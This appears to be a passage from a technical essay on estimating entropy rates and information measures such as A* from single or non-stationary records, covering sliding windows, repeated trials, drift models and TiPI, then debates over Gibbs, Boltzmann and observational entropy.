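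Counting is a poor way to estimate the entropy rate because, even for a two-state system, the number of possible pasts doubles with every extra step. Methods derived from Lempel–Ziv compression, the technique behind zip files, look for repetitions instead. They measure how far back one has to go to find an earlier copy of the last n states. For a fair coin, the last ten tosses recur after about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tosses. A more predictable system repeats itself sooner. Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss proved that for any stationary ergodic process with finitely many states, log₂ of this recurrence time, divided by n, converges to the entropy rate with probability one as n grows.

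Turning such results into estimators that always work took longer. *NPD Entropy* (2021) describes an extension of the string-matching approach to stationary ergodic processes that satisfy the Doeblin condition. Under this condition, there is some number of steps r and some probability β below one such that, whatever the system did up to r steps ago, no state now has a probability above β. Every such system is therefore always somewhat unpredictable, which rules out the frozen bit, the coin with the three-minute pattern and anything else that carries its state forward without error. Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock removed the restriction in *Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008). They proved that two new Lempel–Ziv estimators, unlike the earlier versions, converge to the entropy rate for every stationary ergodic process with finitely many values. They also tested a range of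 estimators on simulated data and found that bias was the main source of error in all of them.

The frozen bit's entropy rate is zero both in one run and over the ensemble, so it does not resolve the disagreement about the bit's individuality. That disagreement comes entirely from H(S′), which is zero for one run and one bit for the ensemble.

### What one record can test

All of these guarantees assume that the process is stationary and ergodic, and Ryabko explains why this assumption can't in general be tested against the record itself. A test needs an alternative hypothesis, and "anything else" is too broad. It includes, for example, the distribution that gives probability one to exactly the history that occurred. No data could count against that distribution, and under it every entropy is zero, so A*, A and nC are zero too.

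Even if we assume that a process is stationary, one recorded history cannot show whether it is ergodic. By the ergodic decomposition, a single run of a non-ergodic process is also a run of one of its ergodic components. For example, a bit frozen at 0 produces the same record whether or not it could have been frozen at 1, so no amount of data from that bit can distinguish the two cases.

If we assume that a process is stationary and ergodic, we can answer some useful questions about it from one recorded history. The formalism of Krakauer and colleagues assumes that system and environment together form a Markov chain. Ryabko shows that we can test whether a finite-state process is a Markov chain of order k, in which the next state depends only on the last k states, against the alternative that it is any other stationary ergodic process. At every record length, the probability that the test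 rejects a true hypothesis is at most a chosen α. If the hypothesis is false, then with probability one the test makes only finitely many mistakes as the record grows. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (2008) gives a test for whether a record came from one fully specified process, and a method for deciding which of two samples a third one matches. Both are accurate in the limit of long records.

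The answer changes if the order is not fixed in advance. Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *On classifying processes*, proved that no procedure can separate stationary ergodic two-valued processes that are Markov chains of some finite order from those that are not, even if the probability of a correct answer only has to approach one. For any candidate procedure, they construct a process that resembles a Markov chain for long enough that the procedure almost certainly outputs yes, then departs from it for long enough that the procedure outputs no, and keeps alternating in this way forever. Yet Morvai and Weiss (2007), in *Order estimation of Markov chains*, describe an estimator that converges to k if a stationary process is a Markov chain of order k, and to infinity if it is not a Markov chain of any order. The results are compatible because an observer who sees the estimate rising cannot tell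 whether it is about to stop.

It is harder still to tell whether two colonies follow the same statistics, or whether one colony's statistics changed halfway through the record. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proved that no procedure can decide, from two independent sequences, whether they come from the same stationary ergodic process or from different ones. Any procedure will keep making mistakes on some processes, however long the sequences become. This holds even for B-processes, a comparatively well-behaved class produced by applying a fixed coding rule to independent random draws.

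One cell shows 0 throughout its record and another shows 1 throughout. They may be two permanently frozen cells with different values, or two copies of the same very slow chain that happened to start in different states. Two copies of a slow enough chain would produce this pair of records about a quarter of the time. A test that must wrongly declare "different" less than a quarter of the time therefore has to answer "same", however long the records are, even if the cells are in fact frozen and the answer is wrong. Among ergodic Markov chains, a procedure can still reach the right answer eventually, but without a fixed cap on the probability of wrongly declaring "different" before then.

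The same theorem rules out a general test for whether a record contains a change in statistics. A researcher who already knows that there was exactly one change can still locate it. Ryabko describes a method that picks the point at which the statistics before and after differ most. Its error becomes negligible relative to the length of the record, provided that the stretches on both sides grow in proportion to that length. If a colony's estimated A* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 bits halfway through a study, a researcher who assumes only that each stretch is stationary and ergodic cannot establish from the record that anything changed, because a single stationary process with very slow fluctuations could produce the same rise.

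Researchers can learn more from one history by making stronger assumptions, for example that the influence of a system's past fades at some minimum rate. Such assumptions, called mixing conditions, limit how slowly frequencies converge and therefore bound the error of an estimate. But Ryabko notes that the data can't verify these conditions against a general alternative such as stationarity, and that they are hard to judge informally. He concludes that choosing assumptions is not a mathematical question and should depend on what one can reasonably expect of the application. Engineers can often justify a mixing condition from a machine's design, but a biologist studying ants has to argue for it from what is known about them.

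## How can the measures be estimated when the system changes over time?

A device prints a 1 or a 0 every minute, and each bit is independent of the ones before it. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 in the first half of the record and 0.1 in the second. Within each half, the present bit doesn't help predict the next one, so A* is zero. A researcher who assumes the process is stationary and pools the whole record gets a positive A*.

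Two 1s in a row have probability 0.81 in the first half and 0.01 in the second, which averages to 0.41. Two 0s also average 0.41, and each mixed pair has probability 0.09 in both halves. (The one pair that straddles the change makes no difference in a long record.) Across the whole record 1s and 0s are equally common, so H(S′) is one bit. The next bit matches the present one with probability 0.82, which leaves

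H(S′|S) = −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.235 + 0.445 = 0.680 bits.

The pooled estimate of A* is therefore 0.320 bits. Making both halves longer doesn't remove the error, because the estimate converges on 0.320. Shuffling the whole record doesn't reveal the error either, just as shuffling tosses across coins with different biases did not.

### Whose memory is it?

The 0.320 bits arise because the present bit gives information about which odds are in force. Whether this information counts as individuality depends on where the researcher places the hidden regime, meaning whatever sets the odds.

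| How the researcher treats the regime | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Counts it as part of the system | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts it as the environment | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Analyses each half separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regime is a chemical state inside the device, the 0.320 bits are the visible part of the device's own memory. Adding that state to S raises A* to one bit, because the state almost never changes. If the regime is instead the room's temperature, the 0.320 bits come from outside influence. A* keeps its value, but colonial individuality is zero, because the present bit adds no information once the temperature is known.

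A researcher can find evidence of a regime by comparing models of the record. A stationary chain that repeats its last bit with probability 0.82 has the same pair frequencies as the pooled record, but it leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty per step, compared with 0.469 for independent bits with one change of odds. Over 1,000 steps the difference is 211 bits, so the record is typically about 2²¹¹ times as probable under the model with the change. Allowing for 1,000 possible positions of the change reduces this advantage by only 10 bits. But a device with an internal regime and one with an external regime can give every sequence of bits exactly the same probability, so a researcher cannot distinguish them from the bits alone.

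An earlier version of the theory by Krakauer and colleagues treats differences in the rate of change as evidence of a boundary between organism and environment, because organisms typically change faster than their environments. By this rule of thumb, the slow regime belongs to the environment. The rule seems too weak to establish that, because an animal's skeleton and oldest memories change more slowly than the weather.

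### Probabilities that carry a date

If the statistics change over time, each moment needs its own probabilities. *Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing* treats a process as a series of random variables, with a separate variable and distribution for each time t. A* then also becomes a series, with one value I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ) for each t.

If a researcher counts over many copies of the device, and every copy changes its odds at the same minute, A* is correctly zero throughout. But if the copies change at different times, A* is again 0.320 bits at a minute when half of them have changed, because the pairs of bits across the copies then have the same frequencies as in the pooled record.

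One can also break an average such as A* into a value for each step. The local mutual information of a pair is log₂[p(s′|s)/p(s′)], which with the pooled probabilities is 0.714 bits for a matching pair and −1.474 bits for a mixed one. These values can be calculated from minute to minute as a system changes, but *Bits from brains* points out that the probabilities in the formula must still represent all possible outcomes. In each half of the device's record, 82 per cent of pairs match, so the local values average 0.320 bits in both halves and the error remains.

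### Sliding windows

The simplest remedy is to calculate A* within a short window and slide the window along the record. *On recursive estimation for time varying autoregressive processes* describes applying stationary methods to short overlapping segments as a natural approach. This approach assumes that the statistics barely change within a window, which is a weaker assumption than that the whole record is stationary.

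Estimating the measures within a short window works very well when change is slow. Suppose the device's probability of a 1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 instead of jumping. Pooling the whole record gives 0.033 bits of false memory. A window covering the middle tenth of the record gives about 0.000003 bits, because the false memory grows roughly as the fourth power of the change within the window.

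However, short windows bias the estimate upward. For a two-state system, the average excess is about 0.007 bits with 100 pairs and 0.07 bits with ten. Halving the window cuts the false memory from slow drift about sixteenfold but doubles this excess. Systems with more states need longer windows. With ten states, keeping the excess below 0.1 bits takes about 580 pairs, so at one reading a minute the statistics would have to stay nearly constant for almost ten hours.

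Sudden changes are harder to handle. A window centred on the device's jump has the full 0.320 bits of false memory, and any other window that overlaps the jump has some of this error. If the odds jump more often than once per window, nearly every window is affected. Gómez-Herrero, Wu and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Assessing coupling dynamics from an ensemble of time series* that windows become impractical when interactions change fast, as they do in a brain's response to a stimulus.

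Another partial remedy for slow change is over-embedding, which includes more of the past in the state so that the drifting parameter acts as an extra variable. If the previous bit is already known, the device's present bit adds 0.091 bits of information instead of 0.320. This amount approaches zero as the known past gets longer, because the earlier bits already reveal the odds. However, each extra bit doubles the number of possible pasts and the amount of data needed.

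### Repeated trials

An experimenter who can repeat a process many times can pool data across trials instead of across time. The trials must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. The statistics can then change at any speed within a trial.

For a two-state system, one can count pairs of states across trials at a given moment. Measurements such as voltages almost never repeat exactly, so Gómez-Herrero and colleagues use distances between states instead. For each trial and moment, their method finds the k most similar joint states across all trials within a short time window. It then counts how many states are that close on each variable separately. These counts are small when the variables are closely related, because states that are close on one tend to be close on the other, and larger when the variables are unrelated, because many states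 are close on only one. The method estimates mutual information from these counts.

The same method works for conditional mutual information, including transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one process helps predict another beyond what the second process's own past provides. When the environment is the source and the history is one step long, transfer entropy is nC, so tests of the method apply directly to environmental determination.

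Gómez-Herrero and colleagues simulated three noisy processes, X, Y and Z, for 1,500 steps in each of 50 trials. X influenced Y between steps 250 and 750, Y influenced Z between steps 750 and 1,250, and the strength of each influence varied as a wave. Pooling the trials recovered when each influence started and stopped, and how its strength rose and fell. Estimating the influences in each trial separately and averaging the results detected no significant influence. They also applied the pooling method to 180 trials from a pair of electronic circuits, in which a computer varied the strength of the coupling. The method recovered the 100-sample period of that variation and the 20-sample delay between the circuits.

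Even 180 trials may be too few to estimate each moment separately. In *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014) therefore pool data over a short time window as well as across trials. They tested how much data this takes on two simulated systems with a true delay of 45 milliseconds. The estimated delay was accurate with 10,000 or more data points, but it was 48 milliseconds with 5,000 points and 54 milliseconds with 500. They then analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 15 people looking for faces in degraded pictures. Each person contributed 137 usable trials on average, which gave about 8,800 points per 150-millisecond window. Wollstadt and colleagues advise against shorter windows for these data, so the number of trials limited how finely they could follow the brain's response over time.

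Gómez-Herrero and colleagues say their method also assumes that changes come at roughly the same time after each trial begins. If only half the trials have changed at a given time, the false memory returns, as it did with copies of the device that changed at different minutes. Aligning the trials on some visible event can reduce the problem.

Exchangeability fails if the system learns from one trial to the next. Wollstadt and colleagues suggest comparing the first half of the trials with the second half, and say that equal means and variances make learning effects unlikely. But this check can miss changes in how the system moves between states, which matter most here. Suppose a two-state system switches with probability 0.1 in the early trials and 0.9 in the late ones. Its mean and variance stay the same, but pooling the trials makes each state look independent of the one before, as it did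 for the mixed collection of coins. Comparing the full transition tables of the two halves would be safer.

### Repeating cycles

If the probabilities follow a regular cycle, such as a daily one, comparing observations made at noon only with others made at noon removes the false appearance of memory that the cycle creates. Statisticians call a process with such a cycle cyclostationary. The researcher needs to know the cycle's period and have data from many cycles.

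Pooling observations by the wrong period produces the same error. Tides follow the lunar day, which lasts about 24 hours and 50 minutes. Suppose a shore animal is active with probability 0.9 during one half of the lunar day and 0.1 during the other, the same probabilities as for the device. If a researcher pools its record by solar time over a lunar month, each clock hour falls in each half of the lunar day about equally often. The estimate of A* is then about 0.320 bits at every hour, even if the animal's successive states are independent once the tide is known.

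### Models of the drift

A researcher with a single record and no cycles can write down a model in which the parameters themselves change. The usual choice for continuous data is an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. With one earlier value it is

Yₙ = aₙYₙ₋₁ + Uₙ,

where Uₙ is the noise and the coefficient aₙ may differ from one step to the next. Antonacci, Barà and colleagues (2023), in *Time-varying information measures*, use models of this family to estimate information storage, the information that a process's past provides about its present. With one earlier value and no other variables, this is A*. If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, it equals half the base-two logarithm of the variance of Y divided by the variance of the noise. For a constant coefficient a, that comes to −½ log₂(1 − a²), or 0.07 bits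 when a is 0.3 and 1.20 bits when a is 0.9.

Antonacci and colleagues use recursive least squares to track the coefficient. At each step, the algorithm predicts the next value and corrects the coefficient in proportion to the prediction error. A forgetting factor slightly below one sets how fast old errors lose weight. At 0.98, an error from 50 steps ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. *Smooth Online Parameter Estimation for time varying VAR models* (2021) contrasts this gradual discounting with a sliding window, which uses a fixed number of observations.

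Antonacci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 simulated values, sampled at 500 per second, while the coefficient varied between 0.3 and 0.9. It tracked both sudden and smooth changes. After a jump, the estimate took about 0.2 seconds to catch up with a forgetting factor of 0.98 and about 1.6 seconds with 0.996, nearly as long as the coefficient stayed constant between jumps. Lower factors reacted faster but gave noisier estimates. The best compromise was between 0.97 and 0.98, though they caution that it depends on the data. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) reports that all the adaptive methods it reviews have a similar adjustable parameter, which generally determines how fast and how smoothly the estimates change.

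The choice of forgetting factor can change a study's findings. Antonacci and colleagues analysed recordings of brain activity from 18 people to test whether average information storage differed between phases of the heartbeat. They found no significant differences with forgetting factors of 0.95 and 0.97, but many with 0.99. Even the differences found with 0.99 were tiny, at most a twentieth of a standard deviation. The researchers recommend trying several factors.

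The method also makes an implicit choice of reference distribution. At each step, it uses the variance that Y would eventually reach if the current coefficients never changed. Just after the coefficient jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, an ensemble of such systems is still close to its old variance, and the mutual information over the first step is 0.46 bits, while the method's target is already 1.20 bits. Most of this gap closes within ten steps in this simulation. If a system changed faster than it settled, the gap would never close, and the estimate would describe conditions that the system never reaches.

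### Time-local predictive information

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, wanted a measure for robots whose behaviour never settles down. They start from the mutual information between consecutive sensor values, which has the same form as A*, and fix the state that the robot was in τ steps ago:

I_τ = I(Sₜ; Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ₋τ = sₜ₋τ).

Time-local predictive information (TiPI) is conditioned only on the earlier state that actually occurred, whereas ordinary conditional mutual information averages over all possible earlier states. The ensemble consists of imagined restarts from that state, which differ only in the noise that follows. When the window length τ is 1, TiPI is always zero because the starting state is Sₜ₋₁ itself, so Sₜ₋₁ is already known and provides no further information. The shortest useful window is therefore τ = 2.

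Nobody can restart a real robot from exactly the same state thousands of times, so the probabilities come from a model. A predictor ψ, such as a small neural network, learns to forecast the next sensor values from the present ones, and whatever it gets wrong counts as noise:

sₜ = ψ(sₜ₋₁) + ξₜ.

Martius and colleagues then ask how a small deviation from the forecast grows or shrinks over the next step. Close to the actual path, the new deviation is approximately the old one multiplied by a matrix L of local slopes, plus fresh noise. If the noise is small and Gaussian, TiPI follows from the spread of the deviations. For a single sensor and τ = 2, it is

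I₂ = ½ log₂(1 + L²) bits.

The size of the noise cancels out, so TiPI stays the same as the noise shrinks towards zero, even though a system with no noise would have no uncertainty to measure once its starting state is known. In practice, any sensor with limited resolution would stop detecting the effect well before the noise reached zero.

TiPI also depends on the window length τ. For the autoregressive process with a = 0.9, it is 0.43 bits with τ = 2 and 1.10 bits with τ = 10, and it approaches the stationary value of 1.20 bits as τ grows.

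A short window also leaves out the most durable information. If an ensemble of balls is split evenly between two deep valleys and the balls hardly ever cross, the valley a ball is in provides about one bit about where it will be next. TiPI leaves out this bit because it fixes the starting state, and with it the valley. Small pushes die away quickly in a deep valley, so L and TiPI are both near zero. A system that triples every small disturbance has an L of 3 and a TiPI of 1.66 bits. TiPI would be an odd measure of individuality, since it is lower for a firmly kept memory than for an unstable response. Martius and colleagues use it for another purpose, as a quantity for a robot to increase.

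The simulated robots adjusted their own controllers step by step to raise TiPI, with τ = 2. In the simplest case, one artificial neuron has two stable states, which can be pictured as two valleys. When the window is long enough to cover many crossings between them, raising the information makes the valleys equally deep, and the adjustment stops. With the short window of τ = 2, the adjustment keeps making the current valley shallower until the state escapes into the other one, and the process repeats.

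A larger test used the Armband, a loop of segments with 18 joints, each controlled by its own neuron. It hardly moved with fixed controllers. When the controllers adjusted quickly enough, it rolled along, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls. It stopped when the researchers switched the adjustment off. Martius and colleagues also put a humanoid robot with 17 joints in four settings for 40 simulated minutes each: on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. They repeated each run from three starting poses. The resulting controllers were more alike within a setting than between settings. The humanoid's movements followed a few simple patterns over short periods and combined more patterns over longer ones.

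These experiments are good evidence that increasing TiPI produces varied behaviour that fits the robot's body and surroundings. They are weaker evidence that the estimated values are accurate, because each adjustment used a single noisy run instead of the average over imagined restarts. Martius and colleagues call this rule a rough approximation of TiPI.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Assumption in place of stationarity | Data needed | Typical error |
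|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Statistics barely change within a window | One long record, with many steps per window | False memory when a change falls inside the window; inflated values when the window is short |
| Repeated trials | Trials are exchangeable, and changes come at the same point in each | Dozens to hundreds of trials | False or cancelled memory when trials differ |
| Matching phases of a cycle | Every cycle has the same statistics, and the period is known | Many complete cycles | Mixing of phases when the period is wrong |
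| Model of the drift | The model has the right form, and its parameters change slowly enough to follow | One record | Delay after a jump, or noisy estimates if the model adapts fast |
| TiPI | The local model is accurate, and the noise is small and Gaussian | One record to fit the model | Loss of information older than the window |

An ant colony in its first year has no earlier cycles to pool. Other colonies can serve as trials, but they grow at different speeds, so the researcher has to decide whether to align them by age, number of workers or first brood. Each alignment pools different moments and can give a different A*. With only one colony, a window or a drift model can still give an estimate for each week if the colony changes slowly enough. Each estimate from a drift model like that of Antonacci and colleagues would describe a colony that stayed at that week's stage of growth indefinitely,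 even though young colonies keep developing.

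## Whose probabilities does entropy describe?

Suppose a snail is equally likely to be active or withdrawn into its shell, and is in the same state an hour later with probability 0.89. H(S′) is then 1 bit, and H(S′|S) and A* are both 0.5 bits. The arithmetic is the same whatever 0.89 means. It could be the fraction of hours in which this snail stayed in the same state, the fraction of similar snails that would do so, a physical tendency of this snail, or how strongly a well-informed person should expect its state to stay the same.

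Physicists and philosophers have argued over this choice since the nineteenth century, mostly about thermodynamic entropy. Their arguments also apply to A* because one standard definition of thermodynamic entropy has the same form as Shannon's.

### Frequencies and chances

On the frequentist reading, probabilities are relative frequencies. If they are frequencies in the snail's actual record, anyone can check them by counting. But they change as the record grows, and ten observed steps can only give frequencies that are multiples of a tenth. Many frequentists therefore refer to a long hypothetical series of repetitions. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a repetition, as with the ant colonies. This definition is also circular, because the law of large numbers guarantees that frequencies settle down with probability one, but not in every conceivable series, so the definition already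 needs probabilities to exclude the exceptions.

Karl Popper proposed that probabilities can be propensities, physical tendencies that exist even in a single case. The snail would then have a tendency of 0.89 to stay as it is, even if it died an hour later. This suits a theory about single organisms, but it is hard to reconcile with determinism. If the exact physical state of the snail and its surroundings fixes what happens next, every chance given that state is zero or one. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) describes how easily this thought leads to the view that probabilities in classical physics express only what we know. Popper thought this was the only view a determinist could reasonably hold.

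Barry Loewer tried to keep objective chances in a deterministic world by using an idea of David Lewis's. On this account, chances are the probabilities in the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. Roman Frigg raises two objections and concludes that one can answer them only by treating the probabilities as epistemic. Claus Beisbart objects that no single summary is clearly the best. Dardashti, Glynn and colleagues (2014) reply in *Unsharp Humean chances in statistical physics* by defending chances without sharp values. If the snail's chance of staying as it is spanned 0.87 to 0.91, its A* would span 0.44 to 0.56 bits.

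### Rational belief

On the epistemic reading, the probabilities express what some observer knows or believes. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave this reading its best-known form in 1957. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts his argument that thermodynamic entropy and Shannon's entropy follow from the same underlying logic. His rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the available information, because any other choice would assume information that one doesn't have. Two people with the same information should therefore arrive at the same probabilities. This makes it a theory of rational belief, which a person's actual opinions may not match.

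Suppose someone knows only that the snail stays in the same state with probability 0.89. Four pairs of consecutive states are possible. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns probability 0.445 to each of the two pairs in which the state stays the same and 0.055 to each of the two in which it changes, so A* is 0.5 bits. Someone who knows nothing assigns each pair a probability of one quarter, so A* is zero.

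That zero is awkward because the uniform prior for the coin of unknown bias was also meant to express ignorance, and it gave 0.082 bits. One distribution is uniform over sequences of states and the other is uniform over biases, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either. The uniform distribution over sequences also prevents learning, because under it no amount of past data changes the prediction for the next hour. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any probability distribution deserves the name "ignorance prior". Probabilities over a complete set of alternatives have to add up to one, so one can't express ignorance about all of them by giving each a low probability. Jaynes's rule works best when there is some definite information to put into it.

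### Gibbs entropy and Boltzmann entropy

Suppose a box contains ten numbered molecules, each in either the left half or the right half. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements. Each arrangement represents a microstate, the complete physical state of a system. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same to someone who measures only a few quantities. If that person can only count the molecules in the left half, there are eleven macrostates.

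Gibbs entropy is a property of a probability distribution ρ over microstates:

S_G = −k ∫ ρ(X) log ρ(X) dX.

For the ten molecules, the integral is a sum. If we leave out Boltzmann's constant k and use base-two logarithms, Gibbs entropy is Shannon's entropy. It is ten bits if all arrangements are equally likely and zero if one arrangement is certain. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior* gives this formula and says the probabilities in it are "obtained some way or other". *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) likewise suggests that the distribution is arguably not a property of the system.

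Boltzmann entropy is a property of one microstate, given a partition into macrostates:

S_B = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates in the same macrostate, or their volume if they form a continuum. When all ten molecules are in the left half, W is 1 and the Boltzmann entropy is zero. When five are on each side, W is 252 and the entropy is 7.98 bits. The calculation requires no probabilities and no imaginary copies of the box.

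This makes Boltzmann entropy suitable for a single system. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* argues that Gibbs entropy is the wrong kind of quantity for the second law of thermodynamics, because the law concerns individual systems and Gibbs entropy belongs to an ensemble. The two also behave differently over time. If the molecules follow a reversible deterministic rule, under which different arrangements always lead to different arrangements, the rule only moves the probabilities among the arrangements, so the Gibbs entropy never changes. The Boltzmann entropy can still rise from zero to 7.98 bits as the molecules spread out.

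Gibbs and Boltzmann entropy agree for large systems in equilibrium, and *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) accepts Gibbs entropy as an efficient tool for calculating equilibrium values. But it treats Boltzmann entropy as fundamental and holds that entropy has nothing to do with what observers know. *The Physical Basis of the Gibbs-von Neumann entropy* questions whether entropy has one correct definition, mentioning a book that lists 21 versions, and proposes asking what entropy is for.

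A* is a quantity of the Gibbs kind because it is a function of a probability distribution. Switching to a quantity of the Boltzmann kind would remove the distribution but leave two other choices: the partition into macrostates, which *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule for measuring the size of a macrostate. Counting every arrangement once has the same effect as giving every arrangement the same probability, so it is not a neutral choice. Physicists have a good reason to use the standard volume for gases, because the laws of motion preserve it, but nobody has a comparable rule for the coarse-grained states of a snail.

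### Entropy relative to the chosen variables

Jaynes defended Gibbs entropy and insisted that the choice of macroscopic variables can't be eliminated. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) criticizes a quantity of Boltzmann's that adds up the entropies of the molecules taken one at a time. That sum ignores relations between molecules. For example, if two molecules are always in opposite halves of a container and either arrangement is equally likely, the sum is two bits, but the uncertainty about the pair is only one bit. Jaynes proved that the sum gives wrong thermodynamic values whenever forces between molecules have observable effects. Despite the paper's title, he kept Boltzmann's formula k log W and showed that for large systems it follows from Gibbs entropy.

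Jaynes then argued that even the entropy measured in a laboratory isn't a property of the physical object alone. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. In one set of experiments, a physicist controls the crystal's temperature and pressure, and its entropy is a function of those two variables. In another, the physicist controls temperature, strain and electric polarization, and gets a different entropy function for the same crystal. He thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before specifying the variables.

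*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) illustrates this with an imaginary discovery. Suppose argon has two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in a metal called Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, nobody can tell them apart. A partition divides a box into halves, with A1 in one and A2 in the other, and someone removes it. By today's thermodynamics the entropy stays the same, because argon has mixed with argon. For a chemist who has Whifnium, two different gases have mixed, and the entropy has risen by nR log 2 for n moles, or one bit per molecule.

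For example, suppose five of the ten molecules are A1 and five are A2, with all the A1 on the left at first. Later, three A1 and two A2 are on the left.

| What the observer can count in the left half | Entropy before mixing | Entropy after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules of any kind | 7.98 bits | 7.98 bits |
| A1 and A2 separately | 0 | 6.64 bits |

Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong, because they place it in different reference classes. By contrast, he counts a system's total energy as a real property of its microstate.

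However, the choice of variables has physical consequences. The second law holds for an observer only as long as nobody manipulates a variable outside the set that observer chose. If the chemist uses her Whifnium, someone who doesn't know about A1 and A2 may see what looks like a violation of the law. Entropy is therefore relative to a set of variables, as speed is relative to a frame of reference. Once someone has fixed the variables, experiments can show that a claimed entropy is wrong.

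### Observational entropy

Recent physics combines the two kinds of entropy in a quantity that makes these choices explicit. Observational entropy depends on a state, which may itself be a probability distribution, and on a measurement, whose possible outcomes x are the macrostates. Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, add a third ingredient, a prior distribution τ that represents known constraints on the system. In bits, their definition is

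S = H(p) + Σ pₓ log₂ Vₓ.

Here pₓ is the probability of macrostate x, and Vₓ is its effective size, which equals the prior probability of the macrostate times 2 to the power of the prior's entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in, and the second is the average Boltzmann entropy. If all arrangements of the ten molecules are equally likely and the prior is uniform, the two terms are 2.71 and 7.29 bits, which add up to 10 bits.

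The definition includes most of the rival entropies as special cases. If the macrostate is certain, the first term vanishes and a Boltzmann entropy remains. If there is no measurement, the result is the entropy of the prior, as in Jaynes's maximum-entropy method. The Gibbs entropy of the state is a lower bound on the defined entropy.

Traditional observational entropy also has a prior, the uniform distribution, as *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) points out. Changing the prior changes the result even when the microstate and the macrostates stay the same. Suppose the box stands on end and its ten molecules are so heavy that in equilibrium each is in the lower half with probability 0.9. If all ten are in the lower half, the entropy with a uniform prior is zero, because only one arrangement fits. The equilibrium prior has an entropy of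 4.69 bits and gives this macrostate a probability of 0.349. The macrostate's effective size is then about nine arrangements, and the observational entropy is 3.17 bits.

Schindler and colleagues regard either prior as valid if the system satisfies the corresponding constraint. But they find that entropy can be expected to increase, as thermodynamic entropy should, only if the prior is good enough that coarse measurements cannot distinguish it from the system's long-run time average. The choice of prior therefore depends partly on the system's dynamics.

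The choice of measurement is similarly limited. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) counts observational entropy as thermodynamic only when the coarse-graining corresponds to thermodynamic observables, such as the energy in each region. It also attributes the increase in observational entropy to information lost in the macroscopic description. Jaynes made much the same point against earlier attempts to derive the second law from coarse-graining, and thought it showed that the increase had no physical significance. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) is more favourable to coarse-graining and values observational entropy because it captures irreversibility from both random dynamics and limited measurements.

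### Can ignorance melt ice?

An ice cube in warm water melts whether or not anyone knows where its molecules are. Critics of the epistemic reading infer from this that entropy can't measure ignorance. *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007) makes the underlying point that a system's microstate evolves in a way "totally independent of how well we know" it.

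Jaynes has a good reply, because his explanation of the second law doesn't use ignorance as a cause. An experimenter who controls only a few macroscopic quantities can't reproduce a microstate, so each repetition starts from a different one in a region of size W₀. Jaynes says that W₀ measures both our ignorance of the microstate and, objectively, the experimenter's degree of control over it. The laws of motion carry this region into another of the same size. For the experiment to have the same macroscopic outcome every time, that second region has to fit inside the final macrostate, which must therefore be at least as large as W₀. No reversible process can reliably gather the ten molecules into the left half from an even split, because the 252 evenly split arrangements can't all become the single arrangement with every molecule on the left.

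The ratios are far larger for real materials. Jaynes calculates that if two states differ in entropy by only one microcalorie divided by room temperature, the higher-entropy state has about e^(10¹⁶) times as many microstates.

This reply deals with the slogan, but the argument still shows only that ice can't reliably unmelt. It would be consistent with a cube that stayed frozen in warm water forever. To predict melting, one has to add that the actual microstate isn't among the rare ones that lead to something else. Jaynes does add this when he writes that the starting microstate will "vary at random" over the region from one repetition to the next. But that is a claim about how often each kind of microstate occurs, and no belief, however rational, can make it true. Followers of Boltzmann need the same addition. They say that most microstates in a macrostate lead to larger macrostates, which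 gives a prediction only if the actual microstate is one of the majority.

Another form of the objection is that if entropy were an observer's uncertainty, it would fall over time, because each observation lowers that uncertainty on average and reversible dynamics leave it unchanged between observations. This works against the view that thermodynamic entropy is an observer's current uncertainty, but Jaynes doesn't hold that view. His experimental entropy is the largest Gibbs entropy of any distribution that agrees with the measured macroscopic quantities, so information about individual molecules doesn't affect it.

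The epistemic reading has more trouble with the past. Suppose an ice cube is half melted at noon, and someone gives equal probability to every microstate compatible with what they see. Nearly all of these microstates lead to more melting by one o'clock, as expected. But the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so nearly all of them also imply that the cube was more melted at eleven. Meacham, in *The Meta-Reversibility Objection*, explains that the Past Hypothesis can repair this by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. He argues that some problems of this kind remain even then.

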